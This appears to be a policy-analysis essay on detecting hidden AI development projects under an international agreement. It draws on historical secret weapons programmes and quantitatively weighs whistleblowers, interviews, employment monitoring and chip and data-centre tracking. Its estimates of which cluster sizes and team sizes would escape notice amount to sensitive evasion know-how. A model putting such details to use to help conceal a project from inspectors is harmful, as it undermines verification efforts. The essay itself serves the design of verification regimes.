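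The Soviet Union knew about the atomic bomb work before the Manhattan Project formally began. The historian John Earl Haynes told the oral-history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project that the first Soviet knowledge probably came from Britain, where John Cairncross was one of the biggest sources. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* says that an informant in the British civil service reported Britain's 1941 decision to begin research on a bomb within days of it being made. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's work, dates the first confirmation from a London spy to September 1941.

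Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, worked out without help from spies that there was a secret American project. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the research had become secret, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. The German invasion had halted Soviet nuclear research in June 1941, and Stalin approved new work in September 1942, according to Physics Today.

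Flerov's inference shows that a specialist can detect a secret from what is missing in the open literature. His case is weaker evidence that such an inference changes what a government does. The reviewer doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference, and Soviet intelligence had by then held the London report for about seven months.

The project's managers feared Germany more than any other rival, but Germany seems never to have learned how large the American effort was. Captured German physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. Whether a secret leaks therefore depends partly on who wants it, since the Soviet Union, unlike Germany, had sympathisers among Western scientists.

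Soviet agents also worked at the centre of the project. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists three known spies on its wartime staff: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. In 2019 Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer. Fuchs told the Soviet Union how the implosion bomb worked, using explosives to squeeze nuclear material, and gave it a sketch of the American design. Greenglass, a machinist, said he learned he was working on an atomic bomb only when his wife passed on a message from the spy ring.

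According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's science information office, Hall contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, but the FBI learned of it only in the early 1950s. He refused to confess, and the government dropped the matter because a trial would have revealed that it could read Soviet messages. A government's own account is therefore weak evidence of whether its secret project has leaked.

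The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) describes an Army report from December 1945 that counted 1,500 leaks, 200 acts of sabotage and 100 confirmed cases of espionage on the project in three years. The newspaper found that the Army had nevertheless been largely unaware that its Soviet ally was trying to steal the secret. If the workforce averaged 80,000, there were about 0.006 leaks per person per year, or 60 times the central leak rate. Many of the leaks were loose talk, and none made the project public. President Truman announced the project on 6 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

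### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its work on them, partly under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that about 60,000 people worked on the weapons at the peak in the late 1980s.

American officials had suspicions in the 1970s, partly from satellite images. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The United States publicly raised the outbreak in March 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found that explanation believable, and the argument lasted more than a decade.

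In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France and described the programme from the inside. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Thousands of people must have known what the work was for, and a fatal accident had drawn foreign attention to it, but a rival got a detailed account only ten years after the accident.

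This is the clearest case of a very large programme lasting a long time. But the country controlled foreign travel and could punish the relatives of anyone who left, so the case is weak evidence of how long a programme of that size would last in a more open country.

### South Africa and Iraq

In 1974 South Africa decided to build a small nuclear arsenal. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, whose own satellites confirmed the site, and the story soon reached newspapers. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments but went on to build six bombs. The Soviet Union also had an agent in the South African navy, Dieter Gerhardt, so the satellite may not have been its first source.

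President F. W. de Klerk announced the programme in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled the bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, then checked the country's account of its nuclear material. For 16 years before the announcement, outsiders strongly suspected that the weapons existed but had no proof. No member of the weapons team is publicly known to have exposed them.

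Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium after Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981. Enriching uranium means raising the share of the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre but looked only at the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspection system largely missed the programme.

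Purchases gave away part of Iraq's nuclear programme. In March 1990 customs officers at Heathrow intercepted electrical parts bound for Iraq that were suitable for nuclear detonators. Foreign governments therefore knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, but not that it was enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and later abandoned. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the 1991 Gulf War described the magnets. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in September they found documents on the design of a bomb.

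*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Iraq later lost a war and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. An inspector looking for a hidden AI project could not count on those conditions.

### Natanz and the Syrian reactor

Iran began work on enrichment in the mid-1980s and bought designs and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. It started building a large plant near the town of Natanz around 2000. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the site at a press conference in Washington, but described it as a factory for nuclear fuel. In December American analysts used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003.

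It is not clear who told the exiles. Some accounts say a foreign intelligence service did, and American officials said they had already been watching the site. Natanz stayed secret for about two years, but the enrichment programme had been running for about 17, so how long the secret lasted depends on whether one counts the site or the programme.

Spies kept finding out about Iran's work after that. The United States Institute of Peace describes a January 2018 raid in which Israeli agents stole tens of thousands of documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Alhurra's *How Mossad’s ‘Foreign Legion’ Breached Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, who said on state television that he had sent Israel information about Natanz and another enrichment site. A prisoner's televised confession is weak evidence, however.

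American intelligence officials told the press in April 2008 that Syria had begun building a reactor in its eastern desert in 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, because the Syrians had hidden its shape behind extra walls and a false roof. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, by most accounts from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the building that September. The IAEA, which had little access to the site, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor.

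### People and physical clues

In most of these cases, a physical clue raised suspicion first, and a person or their files later revealed what it meant. Foreign governments knew about the anthrax outbreak ten years before Pasechnik's account and about Iraq's purchases a year before the engineer's account. They also had images of the Syrian building before they had the photographs. At Natanz, the exiles' tip came first, and analysts used it to decide where to point the satellites.

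South Africa's test site is the only case here in which images alone convinced rivals. A deep shaft in a desert has few innocent explanations, but a data centre could have many, as a drug factory or a plain square building does. Rivals would therefore probably need an insider to explain satellite images of one.

The leak formula covers only exposure by people. The dates in the table also reflect accidents, satellites and a war, which could have exposed a programme early without anyone on its staff talking. The dates therefore can't directly test the formula.

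### Whether larger programmes came out sooner

Headcounts exist for four of the programmes. If size led to early discovery, the years until a rival learned of a programme would rise from the largest to the smallest. In that order, they were 0 for the Manhattan Project, 7 for the Soviet biological weapons programme (16 if discovery is dated from the detailed account), 9 for Iraq's programme and 3 for South Africa's. The pattern doesn't hold, because the smallest programme was discovered sooner than all but the largest.

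Four cases provide very little evidence either way. Even if they had lined up perfectly, four unrelated dates would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. The programmes also differed in ways that probably mattered more than size. The Soviet Union already had agents in Britain when the atomic work started, and Iraq's enemies were looking for a different method of enrichment.

The cases are more informative about duration. In every case except the Manhattan Project and perhaps Natanz, a rival took at least three years to form even strong suspicions. In the middle estimate, a repeat project lasts one year, so it could finish before the kind of evidence that exposed the past programmes could build up.

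### What the cases imply for the leak rate

Dividing the number of insiders who talked by the person-years of knowledge gives a rough leak rate for each of the four programmes. The next table applies each rate to the middle leading project, which has 2,900 person-years of knowledge. The numbers of people who knew about the past programmes are assumed, because there are no records.

| Programme | Assumed number who knew | Years | Insiders who exposed it | Implied leak rate | Chance of a leak from the middle leading project |
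|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 2,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.001 | 95% |
| Soviet biological weapons | 5,000 | 16 | 1 | 0.00001 | 4% |
| Iraq's enrichment | 2,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.00006 | 15% |
| South Africa's weapons | 300 | 19 | 0 | below 0.0005 | below 78% |

The leaks in the Manhattan Project row are the four spies at Los Alamos, and the two years are a guess at how long the average person knew. If 5,000 people had known, the rate would be 0.0004 and the chance 69 per cent. South Africa has no leaks to count, so its figure is an upper limit. At a rate of 0.0005, the chance of seeing no leaks in 5,700 person-years would be only about 5 per cent.

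The earlier central rate of 0.0001 lies between the Manhattan Project's rate and the Soviet and Iraqi ones, which mildly supports it. But the rates for the three programmes with at least one leak differ by a factor of 80, and three of the four programmes belonged to governments that could restrict what their staff said and where they went. The rates also include only leaks known to historians. Other insiders may have talked privately to foreign intelligence services, which would make the true Soviet and Iraqi rates higher.

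A better estimate for a particular project would start with the country that runs it. For a closed state, the Soviet and Iraqi figures suggest a chance of roughly 4 to 15 per cent for the middle leading project. For an open country facing a rival that can recruit sympathisers, the Manhattan Project's 69 to 95 per cent is a closer match.

### The programmes that never came out

The table includes only programmes that became public and leaves out any that are still secret, so its average time to exposure is too short. Suppose that secret programmes face a constant risk of exposure and stay secret for ten years on average. About 63 per cent would be exposed within ten years of starting, and those would have stayed secret for an average of 4.2 years. A historian who studied only those programmes would underestimate how long secrets last on average by more than half.

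Three of the six programmes are fully documented because of political upheavals. Iraq lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed, and South Africa gave up its weapons as it ended apartheid. Without those events, outsiders might still have only suspicions about some of these programmes.

Small programmes are probably overrepresented among those that were never discovered. If so, the comparison of sizes above is biased, because it includes a small programme that happened to be spotted by satellite but leaves out the small ones nobody noticed. Being small could therefore be a greater advantage than the table suggests.

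Some biases make hiding look easier than it is. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Vipin Narang, who distinguishes states that hide a weapons programme from those that race openly for a bomb and those that only keep the option open under cover of a legal programme. Governments tend to hide a programme when they think they can avoid detection, and those that expected to be caught may never have tried, so the programmes on record may come from states that were unusually good at hiding.

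Detection has also improved, often after a failure. The discovery of Iraq's programme led the IAEA to seek wider inspection powers. Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties have no known major failures, while an older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. But that record would not include undiscovered failures.

### How an AI project differs

Baker explains that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because they are rare and give off radiation. Allison and Herzog point out that weapon design and assembly are much harder to observe because they can take place in small laboratories. AI research is more like weapon design than enrichment in this respect, and Scher judges it harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

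The nearest equivalent to uranium is the AI chip, which ordinary companies buy in large numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify agreements on AI, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them and estimates that further tracing would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. It concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of that size with full confidence. Such a cluster draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At the same rate, a cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would draw under 3 megawatts. Physical clues would therefore be weakest for a small repeat project, which would also have the fewest people who could talk.

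The staff would also have better alternatives than most of the people in these programmes. Wellerstein notes in a reply to a reader that young scientists at Los Alamos needed the project's help to stay out of the army. Soviet weapons researchers could not move abroad to work for a competitor, as AI engineers can. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live somewhere remote would join a start-up instead. Having these alternatives could raise turnover above the rates assumed earlier, leaving more former staff who know the secret. It could also lower the leak rate, because an unhappy employee who can resign has less reason to protest by talking. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

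According to AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, by some measures. A secret American project would have to exclude many of them or accept that a rival could approach their families. A Chinese project could recruit at home, as DeepSeek largely did.

The product is also easier to steal. A frontier model's weights may take terabytes, but AI Frontiers describes copying them as trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. An insider who took the weights or the training code would have direct proof of the project, as Snowden had of the NSA's surveillance. Others would therefore be more likely to believe the leak than in most of the historical cases.

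Stealing a finished model would also give the thief the capability itself. Fuchs's information on the bomb's design reached the Soviet Union by 1945, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and they did not test a bomb until August 1949. A government that received a finished model could use it as soon as it had enough chips to run it.

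## Using the headcount to search for a hidden project

Inspectors could compare the number of researchers and engineers a hidden project needs with the number in the world who could do the work. If the project took a large share of them, somebody might notice that they were missing. The middle estimate is about 20 researchers and engineers for a repeat project and 600 for a leading one. These figures leave out guards, technicians and administrators, who come from much larger labour markets.

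### The pool of researchers

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave several estimates of that pool in the notes to their draft agreement. They estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

The figure of 5,000 starts from contributor lists. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues add up the names credited for six models: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They then nearly double the total of 2,708 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and others that publish too little to count. The addition is correct, but the total has the same faults as the lists.

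Those errors are small compared with the companies' growth. Anthropic had about 3,000 technical staff in September 2026. The total rises to about 8,600 if we add them, replace the 470 names for OpenAI with its roughly 2,500 technical staff, and replace the 1,135 for Google with the 2,000 or more on the Gemini 2.5 list. That figure mixes staff counts with names from credits and includes staff who work with customers, so a fair range for autumn 2026 is 5,000 to 10,000.

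The only source cited for the estimate of hundreds of critical people is a 2025 interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who put the number of people he would trust with a very large amount of computing power at "sub-150". That is one manager's opinion, but the contributor lists allow a rough check of the estimate. OpenAI, Google and Zhipu each named between about 50 and 90 leads or core staff for a model, and six developers with that many each would have 300 to 540 in total.

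Scher and colleagues give no source for the 70,000. Attendance figures can count the same person at several conferences, and many attendees are students or recruiters, so the number of working researchers is probably lower. Scher and colleagues' widest estimates are of little use for a search. About a million people work for the main chip companies, but more than half of the 896,000 in the footnote work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones.

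In June 2026 Scher said the range ran from thousands to tens of millions and called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate, but he did not make a new count. The table uses 30,000 for his figure and 400 for the critical group, both of which are judgements. It assumes that the leading project needs 75 people from the critical group and the repeat project needs at most five.

| Pool | Size | Share taken by a repeat project | Share taken by a leading project |
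|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | 400 | up to 1% | 19% |
| Technical staff of leading companies, 2025 estimate | 5,000 | 0.4% | 12% |
| Technical staff of leading companies, updated | 8,600 | 0.2% | 7% |
| Researchers relevant to frontier development | 30,000 | 0.07% | 2% |
| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | 0.03% | 0.9% |

These are shares of the world's researchers, but a government would recruit mostly at home. In a country with a fifth of the 30,000 researchers, a leading project would take 10 per cent of them and a repeat project 0.3 per cent. If the country also had a fifth of the 5,000 company staff, a leading project would need the equivalent of 60 per cent of them. It would probably have to hire many recent graduates instead, and few of those would be on any inspector's list.

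### Whether anyone would notice

Researchers drop out of sight for ordinary reasons, such as retiring, falling ill, changing fields or moving without updating a profile. Suppose inspectors keep a list of 30,000 researchers and at any moment can't say what 5 per cent of them, or 1,500 people, are doing. A repeat project would add 20 people, which nobody could distinguish from normal variation. A leading project would add 600, a rise of 40 per cent, which inspectors would probably notice if it happened within a year or two.

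A hidden project would be hardest to notice in the first year of an agreement, because the agreement would end many jobs at AI companies. Scher and colleagues expect that some experts could become unemployed. If half of the 5,000 company staff had to find other work, 2,500 people would be changing jobs just when a hidden project might be recruiting.

The loss of critical people would be easier to see. If 75 of 400 well-known researchers stopped speaking at conferences and answering messages, their colleagues abroad would wonder why. In 1942, Flerov inferred from missing physics papers that a secret project was under way, but the leading AI companies now publish so little that a researcher's silence is much weaker evidence.

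Counting absences can't reveal a secret project if nobody changes employer. DeepSeek credited 270 researchers and engineers for V4, and if a government ordered a company of that size to work in secret, all of its staff would still appear to be in their usual jobs. Inspectors would need to see what the staff were working on, or find an employee willing to tell them.

### Whistleblowers

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026 by the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or other human sources. Only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher co-wrote both.

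The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a breach. It would also protect relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk. Contracts that forbid such reports would be void. Governments would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and arrange safe travel.

Such asylum has precedents. A 1949 law let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. The nuclear inspection system never had an equivalent, and Scher and colleagues point out that it does not protect informants whose own governments retaliate.

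Scher and colleagues model their proposed rewards for informants on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A hidden state project would produce no penalties from which to pay informants, so an international body would need its own fund. Scher and colleagues also worry that governments might see the payments as bribing their citizens to betray them.

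Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what motivated past whistleblowers and how the process unfolded. They consider whistleblower programmes a promising way to uncover breaches of AI regulations. But a national whistleblower office works only if the government wants to receive reports. A government running a hidden project would not, so whistleblowers would need a way to report abroad.

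Better protection and rewards would help most against large projects. If they raised the leak rate tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the chance that someone talks would rise from 25 to 95 per cent for the middle leading project, but only from 0.6 to 6 per cent for the middle repeat project. Anonymity is also harder to keep in a small team. Only 35 staff know the purpose of the middle repeat project, so managers who heard of a tip could question all of them within days.

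Whistleblowing intrudes little on the public's privacy, and Scher counts it among the least invasive methods. The main drawback is false reports, since a reward would attract people who are mistaken or lying. Inspectors would have to check each report against other evidence before acting on it.

The draft agreement also makes it hard to act on a good tip. It provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. The host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But an executive council must approve each visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, the draft lets either country block an inspection of its own territory.

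The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection. No member has ever requested one, according to Scher, so no one has seen how a government with something to hide would respond.

### Interviews and lie detection

Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and IAEA inspectors may question operators when they look for undeclared nuclear material.

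How many interviews a search would need depends on the size of the project. Suppose inspectors choose names at random from the 30,000 researchers, and that one interview in ten with a member of a hidden project exposes it. Let *f* be the share of the pool they interview and *k* the number of researchers in the project:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − 0.1*f*)^*k*

| Interviews | Repeat project, 20 researchers | Leading project, 600 researchers |
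|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 49% | nearly 100% |
| 30,000 | 88% | nearly 100% |

A thousand interviews would probably expose a leading project, and about 10,000 would give an even chance of exposing a repeat project. The calculation assumes that one in ten members would give the project away when interviewed, which could be much too high for people who have prepared for the questions. It also assumes that the members are on the list, and a small team of unknown graduates might not be.

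The draft agreement allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. That protects an innocent researcher, but a member of a state-run hidden project would have to confess in front of the government that runs it. Private interviews would work better, but officials from a rival country could use them to recruit spies. Neither government is likely to accept private interviews easily.

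Scher suggests research into lie detection, both for researchers and for officials likely to know about a hidden project. The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests of all their staff, but he notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a test detects 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 5 per cent of truthful people, and that inspectors use it on all 30,000 researchers:

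- With a repeat project among them, the test flags 16 members and about 1,500 innocent people, so about 1 per cent of those it flags are guilty.
- With a leading project among them, the test flags 480 members and 1,470 innocent people, so about 25 per cent are guilty.

1,500 mistakes might be tolerable if a flag led only to further questions, but not if flagged people lost their jobs or their right to travel. The AI Futures Project wants better lie detectors developed openly, so that no single government can control the technology.

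### Watching where researchers work

Monitoring employment means recording where each researcher works and checking unexplained changes. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The centre tracked the scientists and paid them, and the income may have mattered more than the tracking, since a scientist with a decent job has less reason to accept a secret one.

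The same approach would be affordable for AI. At the median pay of $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues used, supporting all 5,000 company staff would cost $1.65 billion a year. The true cost would be lower because many would find other work, and most might also accept less pay.

For organisations that could easily break the rules, Scher also proposes monitoring software on work computers, permanent auditors, and in some cases secure rooms without personal devices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor inside an AI company could notice that a team had stopped attending meetings or using the usual computers, which an outside record of employment would not show.

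He also suggests that such organisations collect signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each saying that no banned research is under way. This would cost little, and he expects it to be useless against a capable adversary, but it would make more people personally responsible for a lie.

The burden of employment monitoring falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If a leading project were hidden among the 30,000 people on the list, 29,400 of them would have no part in it. For a repeat project, the figure would be 29,980. Scher warns that officials could misuse such measures for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to extend surveillance. A government could use a register of AI experts to stop them from emigrating, and a foreign intelligence service that stole it would know whom to approach.

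The register would also be inaccurate. It could start from contributor lists, but some companies don't publish them, and the names are often hard to match. Inspectors would have to ask companies for staff lists, and a company hiding a project would be the most likely to falsify its list.

### Whether people or chips would expose a project

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect a covert project. Others put more weight on tracking chips, which are expensive, come from a few factories and need power and cooling. Much of the disagreement comes from the size of project each has in mind.

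| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power draw | What an observer would see from outside | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | a very large site and power supply | easy |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large water chillers beside an unusually small building | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | unclear |
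| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | difficult below this size |

The outside signs in the table come mostly from *How to Catch a GPU*. Its conclusion agrees with the estimates of Scher and colleagues, but the evidence for a limit near 10,000 is thin because it comes from a single program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, and a government could make even a large site harder to find by disguising it.

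A repeat project with a cluster like DeepSeek's would draw under 3 megawatts, too little for pictures to be useful. Power records would not be enough to identify it either, because there are so many data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a country had a fifth of the world's data centres, 20 inspections would cover between 8 and 30 per cent of its sites above 10 megawatts, but at most 1 per cent of those above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would have no realistic chance of finding a small site by visiting buildings at random, so they would need someone to tell them which building to visit.

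Developing new methods takes even less hardware than training a model. Scher's figure, that about half of recent innovations used under eight H100-equivalents, comes from his colleague Peter Barnett. By total computation, about half took less than roughly 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could do in a day and a half at their rated speed. The draft agreement lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, so about half of the innovations would have needed less than half of that allowance.

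The other half needed more, and a leading project has to test its ideas at large scale in any case. It might try to use a cluster that inspectors already monitor, and Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs there for new methods. Such a review could expose a research team that the search for people had missed. It would not detect a repeat project, which uses known methods.

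### How many chips a government could hide

The AI Futures Project has estimated what a hidden project could obtain. In July 2026 the group proposed slowing AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan depends on action by the American and Chinese governments, and the group's *AI 2040* describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

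The estimate is in a supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research. According to the quoted passage, a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is the group's 80 per cent interval, and it assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

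Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, citing the same supplement, reports that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is close to the top of the range, so the reader's quotation is probably accurate, but this doesn't show that the estimate is right. The group writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

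Tracing chips through sales also depends on honest records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

The table applies these estimates to a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's minimum for January 2026.

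| Estimate | Share of the world's stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a government could divert under an agreement (AI Futures Project) | 0.1 to 1.4% | 15,000 to 210,000 |
| Chips with no traceable owner (*How to Catch a GPU*) | about 5% | about 750,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2 to 11% | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips and could declare them if it joined an agreement, so Epoch AI's figure doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project's. But it does show that large numbers of chips have already evaded one system of controls. If inspectors start with incomplete records, the upper limit of 1.4 per cent is probably too low.

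Even 15,000 H100-equivalents would equal about seven clusters the size of DeepSeek's, so a shortage of chips would not prevent a project that repeated DeepSeek's work. The middle estimate for a leading project is 100,000 chips, which is within the AI Futures Project's range but far above its lower end. Such a project would have to both divert the chips and keep a large team silent, each of which is a considerable risk.

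A shortage of chips could also make a hidden project too slow to matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make AI's rapid self-improvement about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to eight times. Its plan therefore lets legal projects progress mainly by adding chips and tightly limits new methods, which, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. Under this plan, a hidden project would fall behind the legal ones even if nobody found it.

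### How AI agents change the search

The value of watching researchers depends on how much of the work they still do. Scher writes that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but that computing power alone would suffice once AI systems are good enough at research. This is one reason he considers secret data centres the hardest problem for inspectors. Lists of researchers, interviews and employment records would be of little use for finding a project that ran mostly on AI agents.

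*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that cheap technical spying will flood intelligence services with noise and disinformation, and that electronic communications may become less secure. It also notes that a rival's counterintelligence service could use AI to predict where case officers, who recruit and run sources, will operate.

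These views conflict less than they seem to, because Scher describes how many people a project needs, while the CIA article describes how useful one source can be. The estimate for the leading project suggests that there would still be potential sources for some time. If AI agents halved its research team to 300, about 625 people would still know its purpose, including officials, relatives and former staff.
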